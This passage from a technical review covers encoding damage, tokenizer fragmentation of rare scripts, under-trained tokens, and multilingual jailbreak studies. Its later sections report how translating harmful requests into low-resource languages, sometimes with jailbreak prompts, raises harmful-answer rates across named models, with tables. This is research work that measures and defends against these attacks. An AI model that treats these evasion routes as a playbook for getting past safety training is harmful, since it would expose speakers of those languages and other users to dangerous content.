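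The gain is small but takes almost no effort. It also comes from a parser trained on one modest dataset, and a large language model trained on many examples of both spellings might not benefit at all. Some of Gorman and Pinter's other examples are more dramatic, but they are isolated cases. In Russian-to-Hebrew translation, the MarianNMT system rendered a verb meaning "fall" as "grow" when the Russian word carried a stress mark, and correctly when it did not. It translated another verb correctly only when the stress mark was present.

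Cleaning can also damage text. Gorman and Pinter cite an experiment in which the vocabulary of Google's mT5 covered Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala poorly. These languages use invisible characters to control how neighboring letters join, and mT5's vocabulary lacked them, presumably because preprocessing had removed them.

### Misread PDFs and scans

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) separates scanning errors from encoding errors because they have different causes and patterns. Optical character recognition (OCR) software guesses each letter from an image, so it can read a letter correctly on one line and wrongly on the next, and no fixed table can reverse its mistakes.

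Missing or misordered text may be a bigger problem than misread letters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918, reports a hand check of 20 passages of about 400 characters each. Eleven were correctable, with errors in only 0.68% of their characters. The other nine could not be corrected because text was missing or out of order. In some, the software had interleaved the lines of two columns, and in others it had inserted a fragment of a neighboring article.

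The sample has 20 passages from 12 documents, so the true share of such text could easily be a quarter or two thirds. A filter that checks one line at a time would pass much of it, since each line can be good Polish even when the lines are in the wrong order. A language model trained on interleaved columns would still learn Polish words and phrases, but would learn less about how one sentence leads to the next.

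### How common the damage is

Kargaran and colleagues trained GlotLID, a large language-identification model, to recognize six kinds of web noise, which shows that they encountered these often enough to need a defense.

| Noise class | What it looks like | How the team obtained examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misrendered PDFs | Latin gibberish from Arabic PDFs, full of i, j and l | Web searches for those letters |
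| Spaced-out text | l i k e t h i s | Generated from ordinary text |
| Binary files | Images and other files that software has read as text | Opened such files in a text editor |
| Latin mojibake | Runs of accented vowels, such as "áàãà" | Web searches for such runs |
| Arabic mojibake | Arabic letters among symbols such as ± and § | Web searches for those characters |
| Replacement characters | Repeated � | Replaced random characters with � |

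They do not report how often each class occurs. GlotLID's output would not show this either, because it gives the first four classes a single label. The list also leaves out legacy fonts, look-alike letters and missing diacritics, so GlotLID can label text with those problems as ordinary text in some language, possibly the wrong one.

A pipeline that sorts pages with GlotLID can discard the ones it labels as noise. Corpora built from the same crawl may therefore contain very different amounts of corrupted text if their developers used different language identifiers.

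Counts of corrupted text are scarce because, as Caswell and colleagues explain, misrendered PDFs, non-Unicode fonts and decorative uses of Unicode would each need their own classifier. They made a rough one for PDFs that looked for telltale character pairs. It flagged 90.8% of the text labeled as Varhadi, a language of central India, and 74.7% of the text labeled as Yucatec Maya.

Three of the pairs it looked for were åí, íè and ñò. They become ен, ни and ст when decoded the same way as the stove line, and all three are very common in Russian. Much of this "PDF" noise may therefore be Cyrillic text with the same encoding error, whether or not it came from PDFs. The percentages are for the two worst-affected languages in an early crawl, so they are weak evidence about the web as a whole.

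*Data interference* (2025) cites a survey in which 98.3% of websites used UTF-8 in July 2024, so few sites now require a crawler to handle any other encoding. But a UTF-8 page can still contain mojibake that somebody pasted in or converted badly years ago. Nobody seems to have published what share of language models' training text is mojibake, replacement characters, Zawgyi or text written in ASCII-based fonts. The Chechen and Chuvash figures are the closest thing to a count for look-alike letters, but they cover only those two languages.

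### Whether models learn from damaged text

The most direct test of training on a legacy encoding used Limbum, a language of Cameroon. For *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language*, Babalola, Ankeli and Ntohsi (2026) fine-tuned Meta's translation model NLLB-200 on about 7,000 pairs of English and Limbum text. Most of the pairs came from a New Testament in a legacy font in which á stands for the vowel ɛ, ñ stands for ŋ, and è after a vowel marks low tone on that vowel. The word làa ("say") is therefore stored as "laèa". Without its tone mark, it would mean "cook".

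The team trained some models on this text and others on a Unicode conversion of it. They then converted the first group's output to Unicode to score both groups against the same references. They scored the output with chrF++, which measures overlap in short character sequences and words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Translation quality (chrF++) | Words with correct tone |
|---|---|---|
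| Legacy encoding | 43.6 | 94.6% |
| Unicode | 44.3 | 94.7% |

The difference in quality was clearly significant in only one of three training runs. About half of the difference came from quotation marks, which the legacy models could not produce. Tone accuracy covers only the words that the model had otherwise translated correctly, which were roughly half of the words in the references.

The encoding did far more harm to the measurements. The legacy model scored 45.8 in its own encoding, where every tone mark counted as an extra matching letter, and this would have made it look better than the Unicode model. An analysis of the unconverted text would also have found tone marks on 48% of New Testament words, when the true figure was 40.6%. A researcher could train on such a corpus and get respectable scores without noticing the problem.

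Babalola and colleagues provide good evidence that a model can learn a strange spelling about as well as a standard one if the spelling is consistent. Some legacy encodings are even simpler than UTF-8. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) includes older encodings for Tamil and Georgian that use one byte per character, and points out that a model working on these bytes is in effect working on whole characters.

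But the Limbum result comes from one language and one model, and the model was writing Limbum, not reading it. Its pretraining data contained no Limbum, so both spellings were equally new to it. A harmful request in damaged text differs because the model has learned the language mainly in one form and receives it in another.

Bapna and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. They replaced certain letters in a finished translation model's test sentences with substitutes and compared the quality of the English translations, using a similar 0-to-100 score.

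| Source languages | Standard letters | Substitutes | Score, standard | Score, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adyghe, Avar, Chechen | Palochka | Digit 1 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Adyghe, Avar, Chechen | Palochka | Greek capital iota | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Chuvash | Cyrillic letters | Latin look-alikes | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Akan, Bambara, Dyula, Ewe | ɛ and ɔ | Greek epsilon and a small-capital open o | 33.6 | 25.8 |
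| Akan, Bambara, Dyula, Ewe | ɛ and ɔ | 3 and ) | 33.6 | 25.3 |

The digit 1 probably did no harm partly because the model had seen it so often in Chechen web text. But the Greek iota worked just as well and appeared in only 0.4% of that text, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation. A model can presumably identify a word from its other letters when only one is wrong. In the West African languages, the substitutes replaced two vowels at once, and the score fell by about eight points even when they looked nearly identical to the original letters.

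Whether a model can read damaged text depends heavily on the type of damage. Russian garbled by the Windows-1251 error should be among the easiest cases because the substitution is regular and the language is common, although none of these studies tested a language model on it. An Ewe sentence in an ASCII-based font is just as regular, but a model would need to have seen enough text in that font to learn its rules, and crawlers are likely to miss or misfile such text. No amount of training would let a model recover with certainty a character replaced by � or a tone mark that was left out.

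The West African scores also show that a model can partly understand text with the wrong vowels, since it still translated some of what it had translated before. A chatbot might likewise understand enough of a request to attempt an answer but miss the one word that makes the request harmful.

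## How tokenizers handle rare scripts and damaged characters

How much a model can make of a damaged or unfamiliar word depends partly on how the tokenizer cuts it. A byte-level tokenizer starts from the word's UTF-8 bytes and joins neighboring pieces, following its merges in the order in which it learned them. Suppose a tokenizer built mostly from English text, with a little Spanish and less Amharic, learned these seven merges:

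1. o + u → ou
2. s + e → se
3. E2 + 80 → E2 80 (the start of curly quotation marks and dashes)
4. h + ou → hou
5. hou + se → house
6. C3 + A1 → á
7. E1 + 89 → E1 89 (the start of many Amharic letters)

The word "house" begins as five one-letter pieces. Merge 1 gives h, ou, s, e. Merge 2 gives h, ou, se. Merge 4 gives hou and se, and merge 5 joins the whole word into one token.

The Amharic word for house, ቤት (pronounced "bet"), has two letters of three bytes each. Only merge 7 applies, leaving four tokens, none of which is a complete letter. If software misreads the word as Windows-1252 and saves what it displays, the word becomes six Latin letters and symbols that take up 14 bytes. Merges 3 and 6 reduce the 14 bytes to ten tokens.

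| Text | Bytes | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 68 6F 75 73 65 | house | 1 |
| ቤት | E1 89 A4 E1 89 B5 | E1 89, A4, E1 89, B5 | 4 |
| á‰¤á‰µ | C3 A1 E2 80 B0 C2 A4 C3 A1 E2 80 B0 C2 B5 | á, E2 80, B0, C2, A4, á, E2 80, B0, C2, B5 | 10 |

The tokens A4 and B5 appear in both versions of the Amharic word. In the correct version they are the last bytes of Amharic letters, and in the damaged one they are the last bytes of a currency sign and a micro sign. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, some of which may cover common mojibake, so actual token counts vary.

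### Why rare scripts end up in short pieces

A three-byte UTF-8 character has a starting byte, which signals the length, and two continuation bytes. As *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* explains, all scripts use the same 64 continuation bytes, so a model cannot identify the script from a token that holds only the byte A4. All Tamil letters share a single starting byte, and so do all Georgian letters.

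The bytes E1 89 can begin up to 64 different Amharic letters, so they appear much more often than any one of those letters, and the merging procedure joins them well before it completes a letter. If Amharic is scarce in the tokenizer's training text, the vocabulary fills up before many letters get their own tokens.

Counts from real tokenizers fit this account. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) compared tokenizers on English and 22 Indian languages. The table shows some of the results, given as the average number of tokens per word. Sarvam and Sutra are tokenizers for Indian languages, and the other three belong to general-purpose models.

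| Language | GPT-OSS | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 | Sarvam | Sutra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.17 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.62 |
| Urdu | 1.51 | 1.76 | 1.44 | 7.93 | 1.55 |
| Tamil | 3.18 | 5.87 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Odia | 6.26 | 10.51 | 4.42 | 2.43 | 2.24 |
| Santali | 13.01 | 9.04 | 5.16 | 13.07 | 2.03 |

Santali has its own script, Ol Chiki, whose letters take three bytes each. A word of four or five letters would need about 13 tokens if every byte were a separate token, so GPT-OSS probably has few tokens for whole Santali letters. Sutra needs only two tokens per word for the same text, so the language itself doesn't require a high token count.

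A script can also be rare for one tokenizer and common for another. Sarvam handles Odia far better than the general-purpose tokenizers but cuts Urdu into nearly eight tokens per word, presumably because its training text contained little Arabic script. The general-purpose tokenizers handle Urdu almost as well as English, probably partly because Urdu shares a script with Arabic and Persian.

Rana and colleagues work for the company Krutrim, which was presenting its own tokenizer, but anyone can repeat these counts. The Santali figures are the least certain because they come from less than half a megabyte of text.

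Sinhala, one of the languages in which Aziz and colleagues found low refusal rates, has the same problem in a milder form. *Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026) gives an example of a Sinhala word that OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer splits into many pieces, two of them unprintable because they hold only part of a character. Sinhala often takes more than three tokens per word, compared with about 1.3 for English. Darshana argues that a model then has to learn to reassemble letters and syllables before it can learn words, and suggests that this may be one reason models sometimes mix scripts in their output.

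*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) measured how often tokenizers split characters. Meister trained 44 tokenizers with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and ran them on translated sentences in 31 languages. A tokenizer built from English text alone split 28.7% of the characters that take more than one byte. One with the same algorithm and rules, but built from a mixture of English, 30 other languages, mathematics and code, split 3.1%. Of two existing tokenizers, Llama 3's split 13.7% and Mistral-Nemo's split 0.8%. Developers can therefore largely avoid the problem in the languages they plan for.

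### How much fragmentation hurts a model

Meister then trained a language model of 1.27 billion parameters with each tokenizer on the same text. The main measure was bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the 31 languages, the model with the mixed-text tokenizer scored 1.161 bits per byte. The model with the English-only tokenizer scored 1.201, only 3.4% higher, even though its tokenizer split nine times as many characters.

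An average over 31 languages could hide larger losses in a few of them. The test also measured prediction rather than comprehension, because models of this size did no better than chance on a reading test.

Splitting words into smaller pieces seemed to help models on languages that neither they nor their tokenizers had seen. Meister tested the models on 215 languages, 184 of which were missing from the training text. Models whose tokenizers used more tokens per word in the trained languages tended to predict text better across the full set. The rank correlation between tokens per word and bits per byte, where lower is better, was −0.57.

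Meister argues that a broad vocabulary covers an unfamiliar language with long tokens learned from other languages, which leads the model to make confident wrong predictions. With single bytes, the model is less certain, so it is penalized less when it is wrong. The predictions were poor either way, at roughly 2.6 bits per byte.

These experiments used training text in which some languages were much scarcer than others. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* removed that difference by training small models, with about 120 million parameters, on roughly six billion characters of a single language. The study varied only how it divided the characters into units.

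For Chinese and Korean, encodings that used fewer units gave clearly better predictions. For Tamil and Georgian, the choice of encoding made no significant difference, even when one produced seven or eight times as many units as another. The study attributes this contrast to how much a character conveys. A Chinese character is usually a meaningful part of a word, while a Tamil or Georgian one is a single consonant or vowel.

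The Tamil result counts against Darshana's argument, since Tamil and Sinhala belong to the same type of writing system. A model trained on plenty of Tamil text can evidently learn to combine the pieces. But six billion characters is far more than most rare scripts have online, and a model that sees only a small fraction of that may never learn to do it. Lack of text would then be the underlying problem, and fragmentation would make it worse.

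Researchers can also test fragmentation on English text, which models already handle well. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) gave Qwen2 7B ordinary test prompts with each word split into single characters.

| Task | Standard tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 86.9% correct | 86.0% correct |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.6% correct | 62.4% correct |
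| Czech-to-English translation (COMET) | 0.685 | 0.520 |
| Similarity of continuations to human text (MAUVE) | 0.904 | 0.399 |

The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, but its longer outputs became much worse. A model could therefore understand a fragmented request and still answer it poorly. The comparison with rare scripts is imperfect because a model sees single English letters in many contexts and may know how they spell words. It has much less chance to learn what a fragment of a Santali letter contributes.

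### Bytes that a tokenizer cannot represent

A byte-level tokenizer can represent any text only if its vocabulary includes every byte that text may contain. Three of Meister's tokenizers, all trained on English text, had only 224 of the 256 byte values because the training software started with only the bytes that occurred in its sample. They silently deleted the other 32 from any text they processed.

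UTF-8 never uses 13 of the 256 byte values, so at least 19 of the missing values can appear in valid text. The tokenizers deleted carriage returns, for example, and had no token containing an opening curly brace.

This defect made the models' scores look better. With one of the faulty tokenizers, a model scored 0.371 bits per byte on computer code. When Meister retrained the model with a tokenizer that included all 256 bytes, the score worsened to 0.399, because the model now had to predict characters that the faulty one had removed.

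Meister says tokenizers often lack a complete set of bytes or characters. If a missing byte were part of a letter in a rare script, the tokenizer would delete part of the letter before the text reached the model. Unlike the replacement character �, this deletion would leave no sign that something was missing.

### Under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens, which rarely appeared in a model's training data, can make the model produce garbled or unrelated text when they are in a prompt. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents an automated way to find these tokens and traces them to several causes.

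Merging leaves rarely used pieces behind. The merge list at the start of this section keeps "hou" after creating "house". Once a full vocabulary also has tokens for "hour" and "should", the token "hou" rarely appears alone. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username TheNitromeFan, for the same reason. A partial character can also be left over when a later merge completes it.

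A tokenizer that lists all 256 bytes also includes some that the model has no opportunity to learn, because valid UTF-8 text never contains the values F5 to FF.

Tokens also go unused when developers train the tokenizer and the model on different text. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer, and both had more under-trained tokens than GPT-2, including the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset to train the tokenizer and the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only ten under-trained tokens in the 20-billion-parameter version.

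The Llama 3 token "ЎыџNЎыџN" combines the Belarusian letter Ў, the Serbian letter џ and a Latin N, so it is probably mojibake, text garbled by decoding it with the wrong character encoding. The string must have been frequent in the tokenizer's training data, but the model saw little of it, perhaps because the developers cleaned the model's training data more thoroughly. A mojibake token is therefore better evidence of what was in the tokenizer's training data than of what was in the model's.

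### How researchers detect them

For each token, a model stores an input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model's input, and an output embedding, the list it uses to score the token as a possible next token. Some models use the same numbers for both.

In models with separate input and output embeddings, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears, except that weight decay can slowly shrink it toward zero. The input embeddings of under-trained tokens therefore tend to have a small norm, or length.

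Output embeddings behave differently because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that would have been wrong. Tokens that are never right all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo first average the output embeddings of n tokens that they know are unused:

u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

They then compute the cosine distance between this average and the embedding e of each token in the vocabulary:

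distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means the token's embedding points the same way as those of unused tokens. Land and Bartolo rank tokens by this distance in models with shared embeddings and by the norm of the input embedding in other models. They prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

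They checked the method on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that the indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. Testing OLMo's entire vocabulary found 191 tokens that the model could not repeat, and testing only the 2% that the indicators ranked as most suspicious found 175 of them. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

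These counts leave out partial-character tokens. Such tokens do not correspond to any text, so Land and Bartolo could not automatically write prompts asking a model to repeat them. The exclusion is reasonable, but the totals therefore omit the tokens that Santali and Amharic depend on most.

### Newer work on weak tokens

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report far higher numbers in *GlitchPatch*. They asked models to repeat each token in the vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and they called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8 27B. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of its vocabulary, which is the same size as that of Llama 3.1 8B.

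Most of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. A model may miscount the letters of a word that appeared thousands of times in its training data, so the newer figures are not estimates of how many tokens are under-trained.

The repair experiments in *GlitchPatch* are more informative about fragmentation. Tang and colleagues first deleted the merges that create glitch tokens, so that the same text would reach the model in smaller pieces. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 40.73% in Qwen, but it also broke so many normal tokens that the total number of glitch tokens rose. For instance, deleting the merge for "rastructure" prevented "Infrastructure" from forming.

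GlitchPatch swaps each known glitch token for other tokens that cover the same bytes. It does this after the tokenizer has run, without changing the merges. It chooses the replacements in advance by testing candidates on prompts, favoring those that fix the most failures and penalizing any that add length or cause new failures. Across ten models, it repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones.

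For these words, several well-trained pieces worked better than one weak token, so a high token count is not always a bad sign. However, the method can only use replacements that also pass the tests, so it probably helps less with scripts where the alternatives to a weak token are fragments of letters.

Sawada and Goyal adapted the input-norm indicator to score a whole sequence of tokens. For a sequence L, they take the smallest norm of any embedding E(t) in it:

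min ‖E(t)‖, over all tokens t in L

A low smallest norm suggests that the sequence contains at least one under-trained token. A test on German-to-English translation compared this measure in two groups of sentences. Translation quality changed a great deal after a small change in tokenization in the "sensitive" group, but changed little after a large one in the "robust" group. The smallest norm was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as high in the robust group as in the sensitive group, whichever alternative tokenization was used.

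This is what we would expect if weak tokens made a model's behavior less stable, but the comparison does not establish that they caused the instability. Rare tokens usually come from rare words, which are harder to translate however the tokenizer splits them. Longer sentences are also more likely to include a weak token.

### What fragmentation could mean for refusals

Fragmentation and weak embeddings are both well documented, but the claim that either makes models stop refusing harmful requests is mostly an inference. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could help people get around a model's safeguards, but they cite earlier work for this. Their own prompts tested whether models could repeat tokens. Meister and the encoding comparison measured how well models predict text and did not test refusals.

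*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that models' safety behavior can change when identical English text is segmented differently, and attributes this to safety training that centers on the standard segmentation. This explanation does not fully apply to rare scripts. An Amharic request split into many short pieces is already in its standard segmentation, and any Amharic examples in the safety training would have been split the same way. If the model fails to refuse such a request, the more likely reasons are that it has seen little Amharic or had few Amharic safety examples.

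Comparing languages cannot easily show whether fragmentation itself lowers refusal rates. When text in a script is scarce, the tokenizer splits it into more tokens, the model is trained on less of it, and safety examples are usually lacking too. A high token count would therefore tend to accompany a low refusal rate even if fragmentation did no harm. Researchers could use Meister's design to separate these effects by giving two models the same pretraining text and safety training but different tokenizers, then comparing their refusal rates in one rare script.

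The models in Bin Safi's tests refused far fewer requests in Arabizi, or romanized Arabic, than in Arabic script. A tokenizer cannot split Arabizi's letters and digits because each is a single byte, so refusal rates can fall sharply without any partial characters. Arabizi words may still break into more tokens than words in Arabic script, which is common enough to have many whole-word tokens, and this could contribute to the gap.

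## Safety tests on translated requests

A token count can suggest that a model will struggle with Amharic, but only a test on harmful requests can show whether the model refuses them. The standard test has four steps:

1. Start with a set of harmful requests in English. Many studies use AdvBench, which has 520 short instructions, or a set of 200 requests from HarmBench.
2. Translate them, using software or native speakers.
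3. Send every version to the model in a separate conversation.
4. Label each answer as harmful, as a refusal or as something else. The labeler may be a person or another language model.

These tests use the same requests in every language, so differences in the results should come from the language. They may also come from poor translation or labeling, which are both likely to be worst in languages with little available text.

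### The first results, from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and labeled them by hand. They labeled an answer harmful if it engaged with the request, and unclear if it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused. The table shows seven of the 12 languages, with English for comparison.

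| Language | Harmful answer | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The study is best known for a figure of 79%, the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the first four languages. No single language had a rate that high, and the average for the four was 35%. A combined rate rises with every language added, and the English requests got only one attempt each, so some of the gap between 79% and the 1% rate in English comes from the extra attempts. The combined figure is a reasonable measure of the risk from someone willing to try several languages, but a poor guide to what a Zulu speaker would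 encounter.

In Hmong, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests, but two thirds of its responses were unclear. It often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 95% instead of 29%.

Yong and colleagues considered the results a case of mismatched generalization, since GPT-4 could evidently read and write these languages well enough to give harmful answers. They acknowledged that they had shown how the safeguards failed but not why.

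A few days later, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a similar pattern in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, using more careful translations. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, and a second group checked a sample. The team tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the same version of GPT-4. Google Translate put the answers into English, and GPT-4 then labeled them. In a pilot, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

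ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests in the high-resource languages and 14.9% in the low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 3.6% and 10.2%. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that harmful answers are about three times as common in low-resource languages.

However, each average covers only three languages. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali, 8.6% in Javanese and 7.9% in Swahili. It was also 7.9% in Vietnamese, which the study classed as high-resource, and more than twice that in Thai. Resource level clearly matters, but it doesn't reliably predict the rate in a particular language.

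The two studies got similar results for GPT-4 in the languages that both tested, even though they used different requests, translators and judges. Their figures for low-resource languages seem to disagree, since one reported 79% and the other 10%.

| Harmful answers from GPT-4 | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
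| Arabic | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of languages and from combining them. The studies also categorized languages differently, with Bengali counted as medium-resource in the first and low-resource in the second.

### Self-Defence

Deng and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a method called Self-Defence, in which a model produces its own multilingual safety training data. From a few English examples, ChatGPT wrote 50 pairs of requests and answers. In 30% of the pairs, the request was harmful and the answer explained why the request was inappropriate. The rest were ordinary requests with helpful answers. ChatGPT then translated the pairs into the nine test languages, and the team fine-tuned it on all 500 pairs.

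The average rate of harmful answers in the nine languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0% after training that included only about 15 harmful examples per language. So few examples could hardly have taught ChatGPT much Bengali. It must already have understood many of the requests it had been answering, and needed only a little training to refuse them. However, the experiment tested the same languages it used for training, so it does not show whether the improvement would carry over to a language without examples.

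The team also varied the share of harmful requests in the training data. They measured safety with 270 requests and general ability with two multiple-choice tests, one on natural language inference and one on commonsense reasoning.

| Harmful requests in training data | Safe answers to harmful requests | Accuracy on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 40.8% |
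| 100% | 97.7% | 35.3% |

Most of the safety gain came with the first 30%. The five-point drop in accuracy at that level could be due to chance, given the small samples, but the eleven-point drop at 100% probably isn't. Deng and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to give short, dismissive replies. They did not report how often it refused harmless requests, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

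### Newer models

Simply translating a harmful request now rarely gets a harmful answer from strong commercial models, but it often still does from small open ones. The broadest comparison is *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025), which tested six models in ten languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to the 200 HarmBench requests in six of these languages.

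| Model | English | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 13.5% | 24.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
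| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

The two commercial models showed no clear trend across languages, and English was one of Claude Sonnet 4's worst languages. All four open models did much worse in Bengali and Telugu than in English. The low refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in low-resource languages also came from small open models.

Atil and colleagues also used AdvBench, which allows a rough comparison with the 2023 results. On the same 520 requests, the rate of harmful answers in Bengali was 13.3% for GPT-4 and 0.8% for GPT-4o. In Arabic, it fell from 3.7% to 0.2%. Some of this improvement may be specific to AdvBench, which had been public for two years and which developers could have used in training. GPT-4o's rate in Bengali was ten times as high on HarmBench as on AdvBench. The comparison is also limited because people labeled the earlier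 answers, while GPT-4o labeled the later ones, including its own.

Zulu, the language with the highest rate in 2023, isn't among the ten. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested it along with Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans on seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The test used only 47 requests, so those rates amount to about eight and six requests.

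Marx and Dunaiski see a sharp improvement when they compare their results with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili, in a test that added a jailbreak prompt (text meant to override a model's safety training). For plain requests in Swahili, ChatGPT's rate was 7.9%, lower than DeepSeek's. The evidence of improvement is much stronger for Zulu, where GPT-4 answered more than half of the requests in 2023.

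Results from a benchmark for West African languages are much more worrying. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Faruna wrote the requests directly in each language, which is rare in this field and avoids translation errors.

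The English requests were blunt, while the others presented the same aims as folklore, historical drama or cultural documentation, and that framing might make a model comply more often in English too. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single answer changes its rate by about seven percentage points.

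Faruna also gives each language a "drift" score, defined as 1 − (refusal rate in that language / refusal rate in English). For Igala this would be 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The four harmful answers that Faruna describes, one in each language, are reason enough to test these languages properly, but the percentages are too unreliable to compare with those of other studies.

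Safety varies even between languages with plentiful text. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. None of the ten models examined most closely gave safe answers at least 99% of the time in all five languages. English was not always the safest. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 97.2% of prompts in English and 99.4% in French. Some gaps were confined to one topic, so an average over all topics would hide them. On tax crime, Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to 98.8% of prompts in French and 67.7% in Italian.

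### Translated requests with jailbreak prompts

When Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak prompt to their requests, ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 72.1% in English and from 10.2% to 80.9% on average in the other languages. The prompt affected the rate far more than the language did, and the low-resource languages no longer consistently had the highest rates.

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer than low-resource ones under plain requests, but that jailbreaks reverse this order. They tested two jailbreak methods, one that rewrites requests as logical formulas and one that uses a prompt optimized against GPT-4o. Their HarmBench results for the optimized prompt do not support a general reversal.

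| Harmful answers with the optimized prompt | English | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 82.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 88.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 85.5% | 58.0% |

The three smaller open models were less safe in English, while the other three were safer in English, GPT-4o by a wide margin. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model has to be proficient in a language to follow an unusual prompt in it. That explanation fits the smaller models and, if it is right, their lower rates in Telugu reflect weak comprehension rather than better safety.

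GPT-4o's results matter more for safety. Its rates for plain requests were 4.0% in English and 8.0% in Bengali, so testing only plain requests would have shown little cause for concern. With a jailbreak, the gap between the two languages grew to 67 points. A model can apparently have enough safety training in a language to refuse direct requests but not enough to resist a jailbreak.

Results for the logical formulas varied more between benchmarks. When requests were written as logical formulas in Telugu, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 19.0% of those from HarmBench and 77.7% of those from AdvBench, although its rates for plain Telugu requests were similar on the two sets. A ranking of languages from one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

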